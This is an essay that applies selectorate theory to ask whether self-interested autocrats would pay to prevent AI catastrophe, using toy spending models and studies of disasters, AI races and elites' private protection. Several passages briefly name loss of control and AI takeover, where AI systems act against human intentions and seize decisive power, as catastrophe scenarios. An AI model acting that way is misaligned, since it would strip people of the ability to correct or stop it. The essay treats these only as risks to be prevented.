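# AI catastrophe as a personal threat to rulers: does it make small-coalition regimes more careful?

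## Why rulers with few supporters neglect public goods

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how the need to stay in power shapes what rulers do with public money. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed it and set it out most fully in their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. They assume that every ruler wants to keep her office and that no ruler, however absolute, can keep it alone. How much she spends on the general population then depends mostly on how many people she needs on her side. An elected president may need millions of supporters, while a dictator may need only a few hundred generals, ministers and businessmen, and can keep them content without doing much for anybody else.

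The theory bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because protection against an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone in a country, whether or not they support the ruler. An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent human disempowerment. It could result, for example, from loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The theory would ordinarily predict that a ruler with few supporters neglects this protection, much as she neglects flood defences. But floods seldom harm the ruler herself. A catastrophe that killed or disempowered everyone would include her and her supporters, so even a wholly selfish ruler might fund efforts to prevent it. Whether she would do so depends partly on why such rulers neglect the public.

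### Coalitions and the goods that hold them together

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, which is everyone with some formal say in choosing the ruler, such as the voters in a mass democracy or the party members in a one-party state. W is the size of the winning coalition, the supporters whose backing the ruler needs to stay in office. A small-coalition ruler is one with a small W, as most autocrats are.

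Rulers reward supporters with public and private goods. Public goods are benefits a ruler cannot withhold from anyone, such as clean air, national security or the rule of law. Private goods are benefits a ruler can give to some people and not others, such as money, posts, a state monopoly or a share of the bribes.

Suppose a ruler has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would give everyone in society a benefit worth $20. If she needs 10 supporters (W = 10), she can instead give each of them $100, which they will prefer. If she needs 100 supporters, she can give each of them only $10, so they will prefer the public good. Supporters would value the two options equally at W = 50, however large the rest of society is. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth $20 million in total, but a ruler who needs 10 supporters would still spend the $1,000 on gifts to them,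 because otherwise a rival could win them over by offering those gifts.

In the full model, rulers supply both public and private goods, because supporters value both and care a little less for each extra unit of either. An extra unit of the public good costs the same whatever the size of the coalition, but an extra unit of private goods for every supporter costs more as the coalition grows. As W increases, private goods therefore become a more expensive way to please the coalition relative to public goods, and rulers shift the mixture towards public goods.

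Most real policies are mixtures too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates on farm policy in Africa. Many governments there set up boards that bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then offered farmers cheap loans, fertilizer and seed. The subsidies let the government choose which farmers to help, whereas a higher price would have helped all of them.

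### What the ruler keeps for herself

The model runs in rounds. In each round the ruler has revenue R, spends an amount M on public and private goods, and keeps the rest. Her payoff is

Ψ + R − M

for each round in which she stays in office, and 0 if a rival deposes her. Ψ (the Greek letter psi) is the value of holding office apart from the money. R − M is her discretionary surplus, the revenue she has left to spend as she likes after paying what it costs to stay in office.

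This payoff does not include public welfare. A dollar spent on clean water lowers the surplus by a dollar, and the ruler recovers it only if clean water helps keep supporters she would otherwise have to pay in some other way. People outside the coalition benefit when their interests happen to match those of people inside it. The model assumes that rulers are selfish, so it is not evidence that they are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that a ruler must hold power to achieve any other political end, so a well-meaning ruler has to fend off the same rivals.

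The less the ruler must spend to keep the supporters she needs, the larger the surplus she can keep. In each round a challenger tries to win over some of her supporters by offering to spend all of R on his own backers. She can beat him while spending less because his offer holds for only one round. Once in office he will rebuild the coalition to suit himself, and he cannot commit in advance to keeping the people who defected to him. In the model, every member of the selectorate has some affinity with each candidate, such as friendship or shared ideology, and nobody learns the challenger's affinities until he has taken power. A defector's chance of a lasting place is therefore W/S, which is one in a thousand for a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of a million. The present ruler's supporters already have their places, and when W/S is small they tend to stay loyal because a new ruler would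 probably exclude them. This tendency is called the loyalty norm.

The model turns it into an exact condition. Let v(m) be what a supporter gets when the ruler spends m as well as she can on a coalition of size W, and u(m) what an outsider gets from the public goods in the same package. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight people give to the next round relative to the present one. Leaving small differences in affinity aside, the ruler spends just enough to satisfy

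v(m) = (1 − δ) v(R) + δ [(W/S) v(m) + (1 − W/S) u(m)]

The left side is the value, per round, of staying loyal. The right side is the value of defecting, which is one round of the challenger's best offer followed by a gamble between membership and exclusion.

Two artificial cases illustrate the condition. If all rewards were public, outsiders would do as well as insiders, so u(m) would equal v(m) and the condition would reduce to v(m) = v(R). Nobody would fear exclusion, and the ruler would have to spend all her revenue. If all rewards were private and supporters valued every dollar equally, the condition would become m = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S). With δ at 0.9, a ruler would need to spend about 10 percent of revenue if her coalition made up a thousandth of the selectorate, and about 18 percent if it made up half.

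Real systems lie somewhere in between, and in them a larger W raises spending in two ways. It improves a defector's chance of a place under the next ruler, and it makes exclusion less painful, since more of what the ruler provides is public. A larger S lowers spending, because it gives the challenger more people to choose from. More patient supporters also accept less now, because they care more about later rounds and so fear exclusion more.

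Rulers with a small W and a large S therefore keep the largest discretionary surplus. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a ruler would most like to head an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, where almost anyone could in principle join the coalition and every member is easy to replace. She can spend the surplus on herself or save it for a crisis in which her supporters need extra pay. They suggest that such reserves help autocrats survive, and estimate that the average autocrat stays in office about twice as long as the average democrat. The results reverse in systems where the ruler formally needs the support of more than about half of the selectorate. There she only has to stop a rival from assembling a coalition of the required size, and the larger that size is, the fewer people she needs to block it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such systems are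 rare, and they lie at the opposite end of the scale from small-coalition autocracies.

### Who pays for deaths in natural disasters

Natural disasters offer a way to check the claim about neglect. No government can stop an earthquake, but governments can train rescue workers, store supplies and move people out of danger, and most of the benefit goes to the general public. The economist Amartya Sen argued decades ago that democracies suffer fewer famines, because elections and a free press give governments a reason to prevent them. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, looked at that reason directly, by asking what disaster deaths cost a ruler. (Smith is one of the four originators of the theory.)

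A study of 1,111 leaders in office between 1961 and 2004 estimated how the risk of losing office varied with the number of disasters in a year and the deaths they caused, allowing for income, growth, population and the leader's age. It scored the size of winning coalitions from 0, typical of military regimes, to 1, typical of West European democracies. For leaders in the most democratic systems, five disasters that killed nobody lowered the risk of removal by about 7 percent, perhaps because relief work gave them a chance to look competent. If the disasters killed 10,000 people, the risk nearly doubled. In the most autocratic systems, five disasters raised the risk by about 20 percent even without deaths, and 10,000 deaths added almost nothing to it.

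Disasters did still threaten autocrats, but Quiroz Flores and Smith think the danger lies in crowds of survivors rather than in the death toll. Survivors gather in camps, where angry people can organise while the police and army are busy with the disaster. Burma's military rulers evacuated nobody when Cyclone Nargis hit in 2008, and within a week soldiers were driving survivors out of the camps, schools and monasteries where they had taken shelter. Quiroz Flores and Smith also contrast the Chinese government's responses to two earthquakes. After the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, a politically and economically powerful province, it mounted a relief operation that won praise abroad. After the 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai, its help was half-hearted, and it suffered little for that.

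The statistical evidence for this contrast is weaker than the headline figures make it look. Disasters killed 10,000 people or more in about 1 percent of the country-years, and in only 0.21 percent of those in democracies, so the doubling is largely extrapolated from smaller events. Deaths had a statistically significant effect on democratic leaders and no detectable effect on autocrats, but in the model behind these figures the difference between the two estimates (0.064, with a standard error of 0.050) could be due to chance. The data fit the theory but do not rule out that mass deaths also hurt autocrats.

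Quiroz Flores and Smith tested whether more people die in disasters under small-coalition rulers by comparing deaths across 5,157 country-years. Among countries in the same region and year, higher income went with fewer deaths in large-coalition countries but not in small-coalition ones. The advantage of a large coalition therefore depends heavily on income. At the sample's average income, population and number of disasters, the published coefficients imply roughly no effect of coalition size, but at an income of $11,000 a head they imply about 30 percent fewer deaths in the largest-coalition systems than in the smallest. When Quiroz Flores and Smith compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of coalition size disappeared. They attribute this to how rarely institutions change within a country, which is a fair explanation, but it leaves open whether coalition size saves lives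 or merely goes along with something else that does. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* is consistent with the regional comparison. It credits peace, democracy and capable institutions with reducing deaths, and suggests that gaps in the data make the true effect look smaller than it is.

### The dispute over the statistical tests

The main dispute over the theory arose from the same difficulty of separating coalition size from the other features of democracy. The 2003 book tested coalition size (W) against many outcomes, including economic growth, life expectancy and corruption, and reported support for the theory on almost all of them. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a flaw in the book's method.

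Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, and measures of coalition size and democracy have a correlation of 0.8. Testing whether coalition size matters in its own right requires putting both measures in the same regression. The book's regressions instead include coalition size and only the part of democracy that coalition size can't account for, a step called residualization. This attributes everything the two measures share to coalition size. Clarke and Stone prove that the resulting estimate for coalition size is the same, on average, as the estimate from a regression that leaves democracy out.

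When Clarke and Stone put democracy back into the analysis, 28 of the book's 70 estimates lost statistical significance, and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated 64 of the 70. According to the book, people in the largest-coalition systems live nearly 13.5 years longer than people in the smallest, a figure they found to be more than four times too large. Larger coalitions also went with lower government spending, the reverse of the prediction.

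In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of residualization and ran new tests without it, controlling instead for the elements of democracy that are not part of W, their measure of coalition size. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

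Much of the disagreement is about what to hold constant. The usual democracy scores draw on some of the same information as W, such as how openly a country recruits its leaders, so controlling for them may remove part of the effect of coalition size. Without that control, the estimated effect of W may include the effects of a free press or civic habits. Clarke and Stone concluded that the overlap was not large enough to upset their estimates. But the measures were crude, because W could take only five values and S only three.

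Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built a finer measure of coalition size from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions. They compared it with eight standard indicators of regime type on 30 measures of policy. It generally did better, including among non-democracies alone, which matters most here because the rulers in question are autocrats. Like the 2008 reply, this evidence comes from people with a stake in the theory. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of how the theory applies to autocracies, is much less favourable. It questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much in countries where no formal institutions govern the transfer of power, finds the measurement of both flawed, and concludes that the theory is "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and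 Peace* (2014), objects to the theory's picture of autocratic elites, arguing that many have power of their own and would not fall with the ruler.

Two other studies avoid part of the problem because the size of the coalition changes while much else stays the same, though neither involves a dictator. *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which the researchers set the rules for re-selecting a group's leader. Leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods to share out winnings. *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes* studies the political change in Hong Kong in 1997, with Singapore as the comparison, and finds that public goods increased with the size of the coalition.

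The broad pattern holds up fairly well against these criticisms. Clarke and Stone attribute the effects to democracy, so the dispute is over which feature of democracy produces them. Coalition size is a plausible candidate with some independent support. The evidence for the theory's more detailed claims is much weaker, and W is not a reliable way to rank one autocracy against another. Coalition size may also matter only in combination with other factors. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, which applies the theory to environmental protection, argues that many public goods require a state able to plan, legislate and carry out its decisions, whatever the ruler's incentives.

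Small-coalition rulers can ignore a flood because it probably misses their supporters, and because they can compensate the few it does hit. But *Protecting People from Natural Disasters* (2015) argues that autocrats, too, provide large-scale disaster protection if members of their winning coalition are exposed to the hazard. The study covers dangers from the sea and measures protection by the number of sea-level stations a country has. These stations are a public good because a warning that reaches the ruler's supporters on the coast can also serve everyone else who lives there.

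## The argument that a selfish ruler would pay to prevent AI catastrophe

If autocrats build sea-level stations when the sea threatens supporters they cannot afford to lose, they should have even more reason to act on a danger to themselves. The argument that a selfish ruler would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe has five premises:

1. The catastrophe reaches the ruler. It would kill her or permanently remove her from power, along with everyone else.
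2. She values her survival above what the risk could win her. Advanced AI might bring her wealth or military power, but not enough to justify the chance of losing everything.
3. She does not expect to lose everything anyway, for example to a coup, a foreign enemy or old age.
4. She learns of the danger, and believes in it, while she can still do something about it.
5. What she buys for herself also protects others. She has no private shelter to buy instead.

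If the first four premises hold, the ruler has a selfish reason to pay for protection, and if the fifth also holds, the public is protected too. She need not care about anyone else, and none of the premises is about how many supporters she has. The premises also leave out the price of protection, which even a ruler who fears for her life may think too high.

### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument most directly. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone, and calls for a treaty to ban its development. An online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, addresses the worry that some countries would cheat. It argues that leaders who expect "themselves and their children to die" would keep the treaty and help enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares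 apply this even to North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but, they say, has never used them because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war. The example supports only part of their case. North Korea's rulers have avoided an act that would almost certainly destroy them, but they accepted the dangers of building the weapons, and an AI treaty would have to stop countries from building superintelligence in the first place.

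Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on an extreme estimate of the danger. They think nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so a ruler who built one would die and gain nothing. They concede that a leader might gamble if she saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They consider those odds badly wrong, but a leader acts on the odds she believes in, and 5 percent is close to what many researchers believe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording.

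For leaders who remain unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares propose monitoring and, if necessary, military force. The major powers would declare that they saw any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. A ruler might then comply out of fear of those powers, whatever she thought about AI.

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to keep humans in control of AI. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in anyone developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces and threaten humanity with extinction. The point about security forces applies especially to autocrats, who rely on them for protection against their own people. But Miotti writes about the interests of countries and does not discuss what rulers stand to lose personally. The physicist Max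 Tegmark and Elon Musk have come closer to discussing this in their comments about China's leaders.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) formalise the argument about countries in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two rival states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty. The model's formulas then imply that a state will join a rival in pausing if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if it considers a catastrophe almost nine times as bad. Between those two figures, each state does whatever it expects the other to do.

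Self-interest can therefore be enough to stop a race if the feared loss is large compared with the prize. But Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as a single rational actor, and they acknowledge that a governing party trying to keep power may make short-term choices that conflict with the nation's long-term interest. A selfish ruler's losses also differ from her country's, because a catastrophe might kill millions of people and she would consider only her own life.

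AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, makes the opposing case. Grace imagines someone deciding whether to call off an AI project that has a 1 percent chance of being the one that endangers humanity. Calling it off would badly damage the person's career. Someone who values humanity's future ten times as much as that career would still see the expected loss from continuing as only a tenth of a career, and would probably go ahead. The loss seems even smaller to anyone who expects a competitor to take the same risk anyway. A ruler who values her own life very highly could reason in the same way if she thought the risk was small enough. The argument about selfish rulers therefore depends on how much a ruler has to lose, how likely she is to lose it and what she must give up to protect it.

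### A public good that one person would buy for everyone

Groups often fail to pay for public goods because each member hopes the others will. The economist Mancur Olson described an exception, the "privileged group", in which at least one member gains so much from a public good that she would pay the whole cost herself rather than go without it.

Suppose a flood wall for a town costs $1 million, and a flood would cost the local factory owner $3 million and each of 500 households $10,000. No household would build the wall alone, and the households may never agree on how to share the cost. The factory owner would build it even if nobody else contributed, which would give every household a wall for free, but he would build it only as high as the factory needed.

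A country facing an AI catastrophe might be a privileged group, meaning that one member, the ruler, would gain enough from prevention to pay for it alone. A small-coalition ruler can draw on a large discretionary surplus, so she can spend far more than a citizen to protect her life, even if her life is worth no more than anyone else's. She could fund a national safety programme, which an ordinary citizen could not afford.

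Olson (1993) later used similar reasoning in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* to explain why autocrats provide any public goods at all. He compares an autocrat to a bandit who stops roaming, takes control of a territory and collects his loot as taxes. A secure autocrat wants the territory to prosper because he takes a share of whatever it produces, so he keeps the peace and supplies other public goods that raise production. If he expects to be gone soon, he does better by confiscating what he can.

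An autocrat who taxes all income at 50% gains 50 cents from every dollar that a road adds to the economy. She will build a road that returns more than twice its cost but not one that returns one and a half times its cost, although the country would benefit from both. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) show that a ruling majority that earns a large enough share of national income will supply the ideal amount of public goods, because it bears nearly all the losses from doing otherwise. The AI argument extends this reasoning to a danger that would take everything the autocrat has. Her incentive to prevent it is stronger than her incentive to build roads, but her own losses are still a small part of everyone's.

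### How much she would spend

A simple model, with invented numbers, gives a rough idea of how much a selfish ruler would spend. Let V be her personal stake, which is everything she would lose in a catastrophe: her life, her office and her future income. V is measured in money, as the most she would give up to avoid losing it all for certain. Let s be what she spends on safety, and p(s) the chance of a catastrophe after she has spent it. Every dollar of s comes out of her discretionary surplus. She chooses s to maximise

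(1 − p(s))V − s

Suppose also that spending reduces the risk with diminishing returns:

p(s) = p0 · exp(−s/k)

Here p0 is the risk if she spends nothing, and k measures how expensive safety is. Every additional k dollars cuts the remaining risk by about 63 percent. Jones uses the same exponential form to work out how much society should spend on AI safety.

An extra dollar lowers the risk by p(s)/k, and so is worth p(s)V/k to the ruler. She keeps spending until that falls to one dollar, which happens when p(s) = k/V. Solving for s gives

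s = k · ln(p0V/k)

as long as p0V is larger than k. If it is smaller, even the first dollar saves her less than a dollar, and she spends nothing.

The table assumes an initial risk of 10 percent and a k of $1 billion. It compares an autocrat with $100 billion at stake, a leader with $10 billion at stake, and a decision-maker who counts $10 trillion of losses to the public. The last column shows the remaining risk multiplied by that $10 trillion.

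| Whose losses count | Stake | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with a small personal stake | $10 billion | $0 | 10% | $1 trillion |
| Autocrat with a large personal stake | $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% | $100 billion |
| The public | $10 trillion | $6.9 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion |

The autocrat removes nine-tenths of the risk for purely selfish reasons. The leader with the smaller stake spends nothing on prevention for her own sake and will act only if her supporters demand it.

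The model assumes all five premises. The ruler and the public face the same risk, so she can neither escape the catastrophe nor protect herself alone. She gains nothing by running the risk, and she would keep all of V if there were no catastrophe. She also knows how large the danger is and how much her spending reduces it. If any of these assumptions is false, she will probably spend less than the formula suggests, or spend money on something that does not help the public.

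### What happens to the effect of coalition size

A small-coalition ruler usually neglects public goods because gifts are a cheaper way to please her supporters, but in the safety model she wants protection for herself. The formula for her spending does not include W, the size of the winning coalition, so a small coalition no longer directly causes neglect. This result depends almost entirely on the premise that she could not survive the catastrophe in power. If she could, she would supply safety, like any other public good, only to keep her supporters.

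Coalition size can still affect her stake, because rulers with few, easily replaced supporters keep the largest surplus. Suppose she keeps $10 billion a year, gives each year nine-tenths the weight of the year before and expects to stay in office indefinitely. Her stake is then $100 billion, not counting what she would pay for her own life. If she needed more supporters and kept only $5 billion a year, her stake would be $50 billion. She would then spend $1.6 billion on safety instead of $2.3 billion, leaving a 2 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 1 percent.

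A smaller coalition can therefore make a ruler spend more for selfish reasons, the reverse of the usual prediction. But spending rises only with the logarithm of the stake, so moderate differences in surplus between autocrats have little effect. Spending differs more when only one of two rulers has a stake large enough to justify spending anything, which with these numbers means a stake above $10 billion.

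Autocracies would not necessarily spend more than democracies in total, because supporters also have lives to lose. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. If a ruler with 1,000 supporters spent $2.3 billion on safety instead of giving it to them, each would lose $2.3 million in gifts and gain a nine-percentage-point cut in the chance of dying, worth $900,000 at that value. They would prefer the gifts unless they valued their lives at more than about $26 million, as rich supporters might. If the ruler had 10 million supporters, the same programme would cost each of them $230, and they would want her to spend much more on safety.

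A democratic leader with a small personal stake could thus spend more than a frightened autocrat if her voters understood the danger and made her act on it. Otherwise, she would have little reason to act. The personal threat offsets some of the small-coalition ruler's usual neglect, but the large-coalition ruler keeps her usual advantage.

### How far short of the public interest she stops

The autocrat in the example counts only a hundredth of the losses, so she spends a third of what would be best for the public and leaves a risk 100 times as high. Whenever both she and the public would spend something, the remaining risks differ by the same factor as their stakes, regardless of the cost of safety or the initial risk. Spending another $4.6 billion would reduce the public's expected losses by $99 billion, but hers by less than $1 billion.

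Without any spending, the public would face an expected loss of $1 trillion, so an autocrat acting out of self-interest secures about 90 percent of the benefit of the best policy. But $10 trillion is a very low estimate of what the public would lose in a catastrophe, because at $10 million a life it covers only a million people. For a country of 100 million, the loss would be $1,000 trillion, and the best policy would be to spend $11.5 billion, reducing the risk to one in a million. The 1 percent risk left by the autocrat would be 10,000 times as high.

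Economists who count everyone's losses recommend very large budgets for reducing AI risk. Jones finds that if AI poses a 1 percent risk of extinction over a decade, and spending could halve that risk, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing it every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent. In a third of them, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. Jones describes the calculation as selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. But everyone in his model pays at once, and each payment protects everyone, so the result is what a population should spend to protect itself, not what one selfish person would spend to protect it.

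Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year even if the risk were near 1 percent, the low end of AI experts' estimates. They note that actual spending on AI safety was close to zero as a share of the world economy. Rulers everywhere have lives to lose, so this low spending is some evidence against the idea that fear for themselves makes them act, but it is weak because few of them may have believed in the danger.

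Private and public interest also diverge in models of competition between AI developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a developer who counts only its own ruin with a planner who counts the ruin of both competitors. If the direct costs of release are negligible, the developer will release a dangerous system for half the reward the planner would require. The factor is only two because the model has two parties, so a ruler who ignores the ruin of a whole population can be wrong by much more.

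The finding that the autocrat pays for most of the protection is less secure than the finding that she stops too soon, because it holds only if safety is cheap compared with what she expects to lose. If k were $20 billion instead of $1 billion, she would spend nothing, although the best policy for the public would be to spend $78 billion and reduce the risk to 0.2 percent. She would also spend nothing if she believed the initial risk was below 1 percent, because with a $100 billion stake she stops spending at that level. Jones finds the same pattern for society as a whole, but society's stake is so much larger that it stops spending only at much lower risks or much higher costs.

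The shortfall depends on the autocrat being able to buy safety in small amounts. Some measures, such as a complete ban on a type of AI, may work fully or not at all. A measure that removed the entire 10 percent risk would be worth $10 billion to her and $1 trillion to the public. If it cost $5 billion, she would buy it, and the public would be as safe as if she cared about them. If it cost $20 billion, she would refuse, despite its value to the public. Yudkowsky and Soares have a measure of this kind in mind, which is one reason they can expect selfish leaders to protect everyone completely.

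### When the danger also comes from other countries

In the model, the ruler's own spending determines the risk, but dangerous AI may come from abroad. If half of the 10 percent risk came from foreign projects she could not influence, she would spend $1.6 billion and still face a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Even a ruler who counted all the public's losses could reduce the risk only to about 5 percent.

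She may be able to influence foreign projects by paying for safety research that everyone can use, but other rulers might then leave the cost to her. Suppose one ruler has a stake of $200 billion and another has $100 billion, and the risk depends on their combined spending. The first will spend $3 billion and reduce the risk to 0.5 percent. The second would have been content with 1 percent, so she pays nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, derived the same pattern for military alliances and other international organisations, and supported it with data from NATO and the United Nations. The larger members pay more than their share, and the total is still too low.

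Safety may also require a country to slow its own AI development, which a rival can exploit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that face an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both race at full speed. If the leading country pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27 percent. A cautious ruler in the leading country could therefore get most of the benefit of a one-year pause by pausing alone, but after 12 months her rival would overtake her. A joint pause could last 24 months and reduce the risk to 7 percent.

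These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes the most dangerous stage of development. If the second country must still go through that stage, a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79 percent. A ruler would then get almost no protection from restraint in one country, or even from a temporary pause in both.

Competing AI companies face a similar problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that would all lose everything in a catastrophe. Each considers only part of the danger its speed creates and hopes to win a commercial prize by finishing early. They complete the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4 percent. If only one company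 adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. Still, the scenario shows that a shared threat of ruin does not always produce restraint, even among actors who would all benefit from it. Most of the excess risk in the main example comes from competition for the prize, which the simple model of the ruler leaves out.

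Selfish rivals can sometimes restrain one another without a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The companies care only about their profits, which a disaster would permanently end for both. They are at risk whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If that risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, racing is not an equilibrium, because each company would rather hold back than continue a race likely to ruin it. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They add that restraint would be easier if the companies gave any weight to society's losses, and harder if they could hide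 their progress for a time.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated AI race made fewer unsafe choices when the risk to themselves was high. The study's analysis of strategies is consistent with this, since the dominant strategy at high personal risk makes safety conditional on what others do. But some unsafe development continued even at high personal risk, and it depended on how the others had behaved and on who was ahead. Rulers might be more cautious than the participants, who did not risk death, but they would also have far more to gain by winning.

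## Which AI catastrophes reach the ruler and which she can escape

The argument that a selfish ruler would pay for everyone's safety assumes that the catastrophe would reach her. This is true of some AI catastrophes but not others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three extreme outcomes. In extinction, no humans remain. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may stay alive and even prosper.

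A ruler could lose her life, her office or both in an AI catastrophe, but selectorate theory models only the loss of office. In the model, she receives nothing after losing power, whether she is dead, in prison or living comfortably abroad. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power, is therefore as bad for her as extinction, even if nobody dies. The difference between takeover and extinction would matter much more to a citizen who has never had a say in government. A disaster that kills millions does the ruler no harm in the model if she keeps her office and her revenue. Real rulers also want to live, so both surviving a catastrophe and staying in power afterward matter to them.

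### When the ruler can protect herself alone

Preventing the disaster is a public good, but it has to compete with a private good, a shelter for the ruler and her supporters, wherever a shelter would work.

Suppose a shelter costs $100,000 per person, and preventing the disaster for everyone costs $1 billion. A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters can shelter them all for $100 million. A ruler who needs 10 million would have to spend $1 trillion on shelters, so she will prefer prevention. The two options cost the same when the ruler needs 10,000 supporters (W = 10,000). When shelter is possible, a larger coalition again gives the ruler more reason to prevent the disaster, because the harm falls mainly on people she does not need.

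A shelter also weakens the ruler's personal motive to prevent a catastrophe. The autocrat in the earlier example had $100 billion at stake and spent $2.3 billion on safety, which reduced the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 1 percent. If a shelter gave her a 50 percent chance of keeping her life and office, prevention would protect only half of her stake. She would spend $1.6 billion and leave a 2 percent risk. If the shelter worked 90 percent of the time, she would spend nothing on prevention, and the public would face the full 10 percent risk. She would choose that shelter over prevention if it cost less than $2.3 billion, because both leave her with the same expected loss from catastrophe.

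China's leaders have long had private protection from unsafe food. The Los Angeles Times' *In China, what you eat tells who you are* (2011) describes guarded farms that grew organic vegetables only for officials. The system, called *tegong* or "special supply", dates from the early years of Communist rule, when Soviet advisers helped set up a food department under the security apparatus. Managers at an organic dairy near Beijing said that about two-thirds of its product went to officials, state-owned enterprises, embassies and international schools. Ordinary families had reason to want the same milk, because contaminated milk had killed six babies and made 300,000 children ill in 2008. Gao Zhiyong, who had worked for a state-run food company and written a book on the subject, said officials "don't really care what the common people eat" because their families had a special supply.

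Leaders also had cleaner air. In November 2011, the South China Morning Post's *Breath of fresh air for leaders* reported that Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's top leaders live and work, had at least 200 air purifiers. *Chinese Elite Breathe Cleaner Air Than Their Countrymen* (Main 2011) points out that the number came from the manufacturer, the Broad Group, which was using its official customers to promote its machines. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but people could certainly buy protection from smog. *Self-Protection Investment Exacerbates Air Pollution Exposure Inequality in Urban China* uses online purchase records to show that households bought more masks and filters when pollution passed official alert levels. Richer people were more likely to buy the filters, which cost much more than masks.

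Yet the same government later cleaned up the air for everyone. AQLI's *China's air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy* (2025), from a research group at the University of Chicago, reports that pollution and public criticism both reached new highs in 2013, and that Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war against pollution" the next year. By 2023, particulate pollution had fallen by 40.8 percent, enough to add 1.8 years to the average Chinese life, according to AQLI (2025). The leaders had air purifiers, but these did not protect them from public anger. So an autocrat tends to neglect a harm she can escape, but she may still act on it if enough people blame her for it. However, the leaders had breathed filtered air for years before the clean-up began, and an AI catastrophe might leave no time for people to get angry.

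Vladimir Putin's isolation during the COVID-19 pandemic was more elaborate. Rustamova and Tovkaylo (2023) report in *Kremlin Eases Quarantine for Access to Putin as Presidential Elections Approach* that from spring 2020 he met only people who had spent two weeks in quarantine supervised by his security service. The Kremlin later cut this to one week and then to five days, but in October 2023 he was still the only world leader with such a rule. Meduza's *Self-isolating for Putin* (2021) cites a BBC Russian Service calculation that his administrative directorate had received more than 6.4 billion rubles (nearly $85 million) for measures against the virus. A significant part of this went to keeping people who were due to be near him under medical observation in 12 hotels and sanatoriums.

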